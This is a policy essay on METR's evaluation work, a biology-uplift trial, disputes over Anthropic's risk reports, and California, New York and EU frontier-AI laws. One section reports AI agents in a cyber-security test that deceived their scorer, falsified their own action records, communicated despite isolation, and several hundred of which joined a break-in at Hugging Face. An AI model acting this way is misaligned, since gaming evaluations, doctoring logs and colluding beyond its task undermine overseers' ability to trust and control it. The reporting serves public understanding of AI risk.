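When Beth Barnes, who founded METR, described its purpose in 2026, she mostly emphasized informing people and checking safety measures. She wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, so METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and aims to explain rather than persuade. She hoped its work would make governments' response better informed if political will became much stronger, find faults in safety measures that companies had missed, and bring more incidents to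 public attention. Her examples did not include triggering companies' conditional commitments, which she said she might have stressed more in the past. On its website, METR now describes its work on scaling policies as past work and its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about AI capabilities, risks and protections.

Objections to voluntary pledges don't automatically apply to METR, whose value depends on how good its evidence is and what other people can do with it. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

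### From a threat to a score

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough public trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology. The worry is that a person with almost no laboratory experience could use a chatbot to make a virus from its published genetic sequence. The best models already beat experts on written biology questions, but before the trial nobody knew how much that would help a beginner in a laboratory.

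The researchers first had to turn the threat into tasks they could safely give people. They chose five that together resemble the real work: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core of the test. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stated goal for each task, but no instructions.

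This substitute was easier than the real task because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project, and because the researchers had simplified some of the work. It was harder in that participants, unlike a real attacker, could not ask a friend, post a question on a forum or study at home. Nobody can say with confidence which of these differences matters more.

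The researchers next tried to draw out the models' full ability. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, over 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All 153 participants had four hours of training in using such models.

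Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice these mistakes or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More practised users might have got much more out of the same models, so the trial could understate what the models made possible.

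| Result | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have been due to chance. Of the three comparisons in the table, only the last was statistically significant. But the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

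The score is hard to interpret because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

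The trial also took time. Participants finished in August 2025 and had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. The paper is dated 18 February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that the models of mid-2025 were safe, and it provides very little evidence about the models of late 2026.

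### The grey zone

Anthropic's evaluation results fell in Karnofsky's grey zone, where neither safety nor danger is proven, and the company still had to decide what to do. When it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had lost confidence in its argument that its model could not help a novice build a weapon, but it had not found that the model could.

The evidence was still inconclusive more than nine months later, when Karnofsky wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He mentioned a "well-resourced randomized controlled trial" among the efforts to settle the question. This may be the trial by Hong and colleagues, which used Anthropic's models and had funding from the Frontier Model Forum, a group Anthropic helped to found. But Karnofsky did not name the trial, and he said its results were forthcoming six days after the date on Hong and colleagues' paper.

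Testers end up in the grey zone because written questions no longer provide evidence that a model is safe once it answers them well. Showing that a capable model is dangerous requires an experiment with people, which is slow and can produce, as this one did, a range that includes both no effect and a large effect.

Karnofsky now thinks he was wrong to imagine that a model would cross a single line. The line was supposed to come early enough to stop a company from imposing serious risks on the world, and late enough for the evidence to support a campaign for global action. He now expects companies to spend a long time in a grey zone between those two points.

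Evaluations can still trigger action when their results are uncertain. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it was unsure whether its model needed them. Karnofsky also thinks scaling policies had some success in tying tests to action, because companies responded to higher scores by admitting more risk and spending more on safeguards, as well as by writing harder tests. But the ASL-3 protections were affordable. A company may filter its model's answers because of an uncertain result and still build the next model, and a government may not force it to stop.

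### Models that outgrow or recognise the test

METR has a different problem with its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

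Without enough long tasks, testers cannot distinguish a model that can do two days' work from one that can do a week's. That difference would matter a great deal to a government trying to judge how soon AI could run research projects by itself. Long tasks are expensive to make, partly because someone has to measure how long skilled people take to do them.

Better tasks will not help if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training made the models trustworthy or only taught them to do well on those tests.

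The July break-in at Hugging Face is an extreme case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that knew they were in a cyber-security evaluation and tried to work out how its automated scorer would judge them. Many tried to deceive the scorer. Some falsified parts of the record of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. Evaluators use these records to decide whether a score is genuine, so an agent that can alter them can corrupt both the score and the evidence used to check it.

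The test was also partly at fault, because its designers had not realised that some of the software could not be attacked in the way they specified. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given these impossible tasks. Evaluators can learn nothing about a model's ability from its failure on such a task, and a success probably means that it cheated.

### What outsiders found at Hugging Face

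OpenAI's first public explanation was that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, as The Decoder reported in July. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

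They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some risked their own scores on experiments to gain information for the others. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

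Hundreds of agents cooperating to fool the system that judges them is much closer to what people mean by losing control of AI than agents only trying to get the answers would be. If they had only been trying to get the answers, a company might reasonably respond by storing the answers more securely.

It is less clear how much of this the public would have learned without METR. OpenAI published its own report the same day, partly informed by METR's work, and might eventually have reached the same conclusions alone. But METR did improve the evidence. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited METR back twice, first to answer its questions about the data and then to give it a more complete set of transcripts.

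The investigation also had serious limits. METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The three people working on it had far more material than they could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty.

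Other work by METR has found weaknesses in companies' monitoring that they can fix at once, without a threshold, a law or an agreed theory of AI risk. In March 2026, a METR staff member reported finding several new weaknesses after spending three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR and Redwood reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI.

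METR has also collected information that companies do not normally publish. Its catalogue of incidents includes some that companies reported to it privately, as METR (2026) explained in its June progress report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for its Frontier Risk Report. METR says each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, but had no editorial control.

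### Checking a company's claims

METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are a more direct test of whether outside checking works, because METR has sometimes disagreed with Anthropic. In March 2026, METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR 2026). Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

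In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with what METR disclosed about the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both descriptions were accurate, but the public one was more reassuring.

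On the same day, METR published a separate and much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over about 11 weeks, its researchers analysed internal data and interviewed employees. Their main statistical estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

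A measurement this uncertain is hard to use as a trigger. The estimate of 1.9 falls just short of the doubling that would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but the interval includes factors well above and well below that threshold. Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed, according to a comment thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Deciding whether it has been crossed therefore requires judgement, which the policy leaves to Anthropic.

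Even a precise answer would not have required Anthropic to do much, because its main obligation at this threshold, as Williams and Freund explain, is to pursue the relevant goals in its own Roadmap. METR's findings were probably more useful as public information. Thezvi notes that on released models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot test those without the company's help.

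Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR added a higher estimate from people outside Anthropic, which matters because the company's staff can be poor judges of their progress. Employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

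Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

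His safety argument is serious, but the company also had a strong financial reason to keep the details secret. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. An outsider cannot tell whether the company removed a given passage for safety or for financial reasons.

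Cotra had warned about the general problem in September. In her view, people talk about "auditing" AI companies as though auditors already had standards to apply. The science of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control is young and has no settled methods, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. She argues that nobody can develop proper standards if the public has to rely on opaque judgements. A financial auditor can keep a client's accounts confidential because other accountants know what the auditor was supposed to check. AI evaluators are still working out what to check, so they need other researchers to see their evidence and find their mistakes.

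### Money, access and goodwill

METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It now also bans gifts from their employees. In an earlier appeal for donations, Barnes wrote that METR was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She gave these gifts as an example of a conflicting incentive, since METR might hesitate to criticise its donors' employers.

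METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, which Barnes listed as another conflicting incentive. The Hugging Face investigation alone used roughly $400,000 worth. Donors could cover a bill of that size, but they could not have bought the transcripts or the six days at OpenAI, which only OpenAI could provide.

This dependence on goodwill affects what evaluators write. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that its researchers worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this worry influenced some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR's openness about this pressure is reassuring, but a larger budget would not remove the pressure, because evaluators cannot do this kind of work unless companies invite them.

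Donors do have some influence over staffing. Barnes wrote that hiring was the main limit on METR's work, and that it had to compete with the pay at AI companies for people who understood how those companies train their models. (Whether these people could do more good elsewhere is a separate question.)

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to place evaluators inside their companies to make outside access more dependable. But according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

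Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly criticise those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

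On paper, these terms are better than those METR had before:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could withhold from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public evidence at four companies | Any non-public evidence it did not approve |
| Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts and messages, over six days at OpenAI | Any non-public information |
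| Acceleration study | Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, over about 11 weeks | Any non-public information |
| Embedded team | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Information in narrowly defined categories |

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created three tiers of access, and the lowest covers narrow investigations whose results evaluators cannot publish without its approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

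Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which meets the financial part of that standard. But Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, as critics told Reuters, and could choose less demanding ones in future. The day before the announcement, METR proposed some safeguards, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

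No difficult case had tested the new terms by early November. McCandlish said the acceleration study had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions do not show that Anthropic has broken its promise. But they suggest what difficult cases will look like, because Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it cannot share publicly, and evaluators need that kind of information to explain why AI progress is speeding up.

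When Anthropic announced its terms, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported only that OpenAI would also let third parties evaluate its models. OpenAI does grant access for particular projects, such as the three weeks METR and Redwood spent attacking its monitoring, but that is not the same as giving a team a permanent place inside the company.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But METR's researchers lack the bank inspectors' legal right to be there, which prevents a bank from removing inspectors when it dislikes their findings.

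## How voluntary practices have fed into law

Supporters of voluntary AI safety measures hoped that a few developers would show that some practices were workable, and that legislators would then require them of everyone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he hoped governments might go as far as requiring particular protections, or letting companies build or release certain models only once the protections were in place.

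Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now expect large developers to have a safety framework and follow it. They mostly let each company decide what to promise in it.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to work out how the state should regulate frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The bill that followed, SB 53, passed the state Senate by 37 votes to none. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

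In the opening findings of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. But some developers reported too little or inconsistently, so the legislators made reporting compulsory.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyber-attack without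 meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Comparing the statute with the nine elements that METR counted in company frameworks shows how much of them became law:

| Element of company frameworks | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Explain how the company sets and assesses them |
| Deployment protections | Explain how it applies protections in response to its assessments |
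| Weight security | Explain how it secures unreleased weights |
| Accountability | Explain its internal governance and its use of third parties |
| Updates | Review the framework yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
| Timing of evaluations | Publish summaries of risk assessments by the time of release, with no set schedule for tests |
| Halting deployment | Explain how it reviews risks and protections when deciding on a release, with no duty to hold back |
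| Halting development | No requirement |
| Full elicitation | No requirement |

Most of the twelve frameworks METR examined in 2025 already described when the company would hold back a release or stop development. Legislators could therefore have required every large developer to set such conditions without inventing anything. They may have distinguished between practices companies followed and those they had only promised to follow.

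SB 53's duty to justify changes improves on the voluntary system, under which xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear explanation. But a developer can still weaken its framework, and the law gives the state no power to reject the developer's reasons as inadequate.

A company also does not have to use its most ambitious policy to satisfy the law. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations. This may simply keep legal duties apart from experimental goals, but it also means that a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not automatically become enforceable. Because SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer would advise putting as few demanding promises as possible in the compliance document.

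Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the main duties, so a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more through bad publicity than through the fine. The Attorney General also has to learn of the violation, which the law makes easier by protecting employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report violations by their company.

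Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A catastrophe counts as a critical safety incident, but the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it is aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, materially increases catastrophic risk, and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a cyber-security test, would meet the definition, though most people would consider it serious.

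Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's records law. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports cover much of the same material, as Williams and Freund observe. People outside government can read those reports, so the voluntary practice is still useful where a legal duty overlaps with it.

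SB 53 is stricter than some company policies about risks that competitors' models also pose. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available from a public source, but not information available only from another company's AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk under this definition just because a competitor's model gives the same dangerous advice. However, the statute does not forbid a developer from including an escape clause in its framework.

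### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes her agreement with legislators to bring the act closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

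The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The main differences are in supervision:

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
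| Framework | Describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred |
| Reports on internal models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts |
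| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The new office in New York may matter more than the larger fines, because it gives the state a permanent staff whose job is to understand large developers. That would make a stricter law easier to administer later. The office will be able to make rules, and large developers will pay its costs. They must also file a statement every two years with details of their ownership and a contact for official questions.

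In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would go further by requiring the office to set minimum standards for company frameworks, so that they prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). The Senate referred it to a committee. If it passed, New York would start to judge what a framework promises, as well as whether the company has published one and kept to it.

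### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice whose safety and security chapter sets out one way to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

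*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) borrows most from company practice in its opening commitment, under which signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. The code goes further than the American laws in two ways. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable, and otherwise to reduce those risks first, which may mean withholding the model. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

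The first of these promises resembles a conditional pause in which each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a developer with lax criteria might never have to stop. How much the promise restrains developers depends on whether European officials are willing to challenge those criteria.

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to follow a year later. Those powers include demanding information, gaining access to models and ordering recalls. A recall would cost a large developer far more than a $1 million fine, though it would come after the model's release. The Commission says the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

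### Outside audits

Independent audits have been harder to write into law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this requirement would not start until 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires large developers only to explain how they use outside assessors and to disclose how involved those assessors were with each new model.

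New York dropped a similar duty. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December required an annual independent audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Amendments replaced that version with duties based on California's, which include no compulsory audit.

This fits Karnofsky's observation that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. Publishing a framework was common by 2025, but only a few companies had promised even a limited outside review of their compliance.

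Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also create demand for outside evaluators. Such laws could give evaluators access that donor funding cannot guarantee, because a company that needs an audit to comply cannot stop inviting outsiders in. But a legal deadline does not establish what auditors should check, so if evaluators have not agreed on good standards by then, companies may satisfy the law with audits that reveal very little.

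A New York State Senate bill, also from Gounardes, covers third-party verification that companies follow their frameworks. It defines a verifier as someone the developer retains or engages, and excludes the developer's affiliates. A company could therefore choose its own verifier and might favour a lenient one. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates, so much of this work could go to commercial auditors with more reason to please their clients.

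### What Karnofsky concedes

Karnofsky counts these laws as a partial success. He writes that a requirement to have something like a scaling policy makes up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing. But he says no government has come close to requiring specific ambitious protections, or a pause under set conditions. The European code comes nearest to requiring a pause, although each company defines its own conditions.

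He attributes this mainly to politics. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure is feasible without unduly slowing the AI industry, so they are likely to accept a reporting duty and reject a rule that could delay a major model. His hope that company practices would serve as a floor has come true in a modest sense, since lagging companies now have to do some of what the leading ones already did, though the leaders have had to change much less.

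Another obstacle, besides politics, is that companies were supposed to work out the practical details a law would need but have not done so for the most dangerous models. Karnofsky thinks developers know roughly what protections to list for models that could help novices build weapons, because Anthropic already uses them. He says they can specify much less for more capable systems. If governments asked him today for rules that would keep risks low, he would suggest something like the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines. Each developer would have to make a convincing case that its model was safe, but could choose how to make it safe.

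That would be much stronger than SB 53, because the government could refuse a weak case. Regulators would need to be able to recognise a weak case, so evaluation methods and trained staff would be valuable even if company frameworks contributed nothing else. A donor who wants such a system therefore has a reason to fund evaluation research even if companies break their pledges.

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause could influence lawmakers in either direction. Karnofsky acknowledges that they might dismiss Anthropic's recommendations as empty talk, because the company does not plan to follow all of them on its own. They might also conclude that companies cannot keep risks low without regulation, and that the existing transparency laws are not enough. He thinks both views are mostly true.

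### Who deserves the credit

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Their claim is strongest for the two American laws, which require companies to produce the same kind of document and whose drafters explicitly mention the voluntary frameworks. It is weaker for the AI Act itself, because European negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, only three months after Anthropic published the first scaling policy. Frameworks had much more time to influence the Act's code of practice, which appeared in 2025.

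Experts also carried ideas from one setting to the other. Markus Anderljung, whom Williams and Freund thank for comments on their article, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the code. This makes it hard to tell how much lawmakers learned from watching companies and how much they learned from specialists who might have given similar advice anyway.

Oliver Habryka disputes that if-then commitments have entered law. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he classes the AI Act as mostly direct regulation because it imposes duties on every frontier developer as soon as it applies, whether or not a model has shown a dangerous ability. He knew of no serious proposal for a law containing if-then commitments, and thought nobody had worked out how the result of a capability test could trigger government action. He thought only thresholds based on computing power had a real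 chance of becoming law. Supporters of scaling policies had once presented their approach as a better-targeted alternative to such thresholds.

Karnofsky replied that SB 53 and the European code both contain significant elements of the scaling-policy approach. He thought Habryka was comparing a narrow campaign for company policies with a very broad category of direct regulation. Among narrow goals, he argued, frameworks have made some progress in law while explicit attempts to slow AI have made none. He also thinks the broader practice of testing for danger, adding protections and reporting on both has made more progress than the broad category of direct regulation.

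The disagreement is partly about what counts as a conditional law. SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to decide which companies it covers, as Habryka's account would predict. It then requires each large developer to describe its own capability thresholds, and penalises developers that break their own frameworks. So the state can enforce an if-then commitment, but only one that a company has chosen to write. This is close to the approach Transformer favoured in 2024.

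Even if Karnofsky is right about the content of the laws, they might have passed without the frameworks. Legislators often start by requiring an industry to disclose information, and California had already tried to regulate frontier AI. There is good evidence that the frameworks influenced the wording, but much weaker evidence on whether they made legislation more likely, which is what a donor would most want to know.

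Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had supported scaling policies largely because he expected them to lead to regulation. In February 2026, he wrote that this was now "extremely unlikely to happen", so people should think less of the original plan. He said Anthropic's new policy relied on transparency instead. SB 53 had already been in force for almost two months, so he presumably meant regulation that would restrict dangerous models, not laws that require companies to publish documents. His judgement is notable because he had firmly defended the old policy. However, it concerns political prospects and does not show that better-designed policies would also have failed.

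### A new voluntary accord in Washington

Congress had not passed comparable binding rules when the White House again turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but courts cannot enforce it.

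Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the new accord includes auditors. If they do serious work, they could show legislators that regular audits are practical. The accord alone cannot ensure serious audits, because a company faces no legal penalty for choosing a weak auditor or ignoring a critical one. Trump said that he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

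State AI laws remain vulnerable to federal action. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump later issued an executive order aimed at limiting such regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge one, and Congress can override state laws directly.

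California prepared for a federal standard. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules if they are at least as strict as its own, and it does not apply where federal law overrides it. A strong federal law could extend California's approach to the whole country, while one that cancelled state rules without replacing them would make the frameworks voluntary again in the United States.

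## The objection that this reasoning lowers ambition

Company frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and Europe, but stronger laws might have passed if nobody had promoted the frameworks. Critics argue that pledges and tests may absorb people and money that would otherwise have gone into campaigning, and that weak policies may convince officials and the public that somebody is already dealing with the danger. They also argue that voluntary steps may reduce demand for compulsory ones, even among people who know how little the voluntary steps achieve. Some add that funders who treat strong measures as impossible make them less likely to be adopted.

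### How much of the field went into pledges and tests

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argued that around 2023 people in AI safety could have told policymakers that AI progress was already too fast and pressed for measures to slow it immediately, such as limits on the computing power used in training. Most instead chose to seek conditional promises. Some built organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to develop the tests, while others joined companies and governments to write the promises. Habryka thinks this decision did more than any other to determine where people in the field worked, and he calls the effort a huge waste of resources.

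Another commenter objected that many people, including some at Redwood Research, had continued to work on understanding and reducing the risk of misaligned AI. Habryka agreed, but estimated that around 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved into plans based on conditional promises. The estimate was his impression, informed by assessing grants to METR and Apollo and talking to many people who were thinking of joining them.

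Habryka first said that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic, and that most safety work there in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound "remotely right". He said the policy had given much of the work a common framework, but most of it would have made sense anyway. Habryka then corrected this estimate too, lowering it to 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

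This correction makes the 60% figure hard to accept for the whole field. If half the talent is at Anthropic and the policy accounts for a fifth of the work there, Anthropic contributes ten percentage points. The total would reach 60% only if everyone outside Anthropic worked on evaluations or conditional promises, and Habryka does not claim that. If 60% of them do, the total is 40%, which is still a very large share to commit to one plan but less than "most".

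Karnofsky also objected to counting evaluations and if-then commitments together. He wrote that people were working on evaluations before anyone proposed if-then commitments, and that evaluations had attracted more resources at almost every stage. Evaluations also have uses that do not depend on a company keeping a promise. Habryka accepted that METR's testing came first, but remembered both ideas becoming fashionable at about the same time because the case for one supported the case for the other.

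The timing partly supports Habryka, because Open Philanthropy issued its first call for benchmarks two months after METR proposed scaling policies. But METR raised most of its large 2026 funding after Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, so donors evidently have other reasons to pay for evaluations now. Habryka accepts that people who joined evaluation organisations had a reasonable fallback, because their tests could still inform the public and policymakers if the promises failed.

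### Whether those people would have campaigned

Barnes doubted that METR had taken many experienced people away from other safety work. She wrote that only two or three of its employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. She tracks this when hiring because she does not want to draw people away from other useful work.

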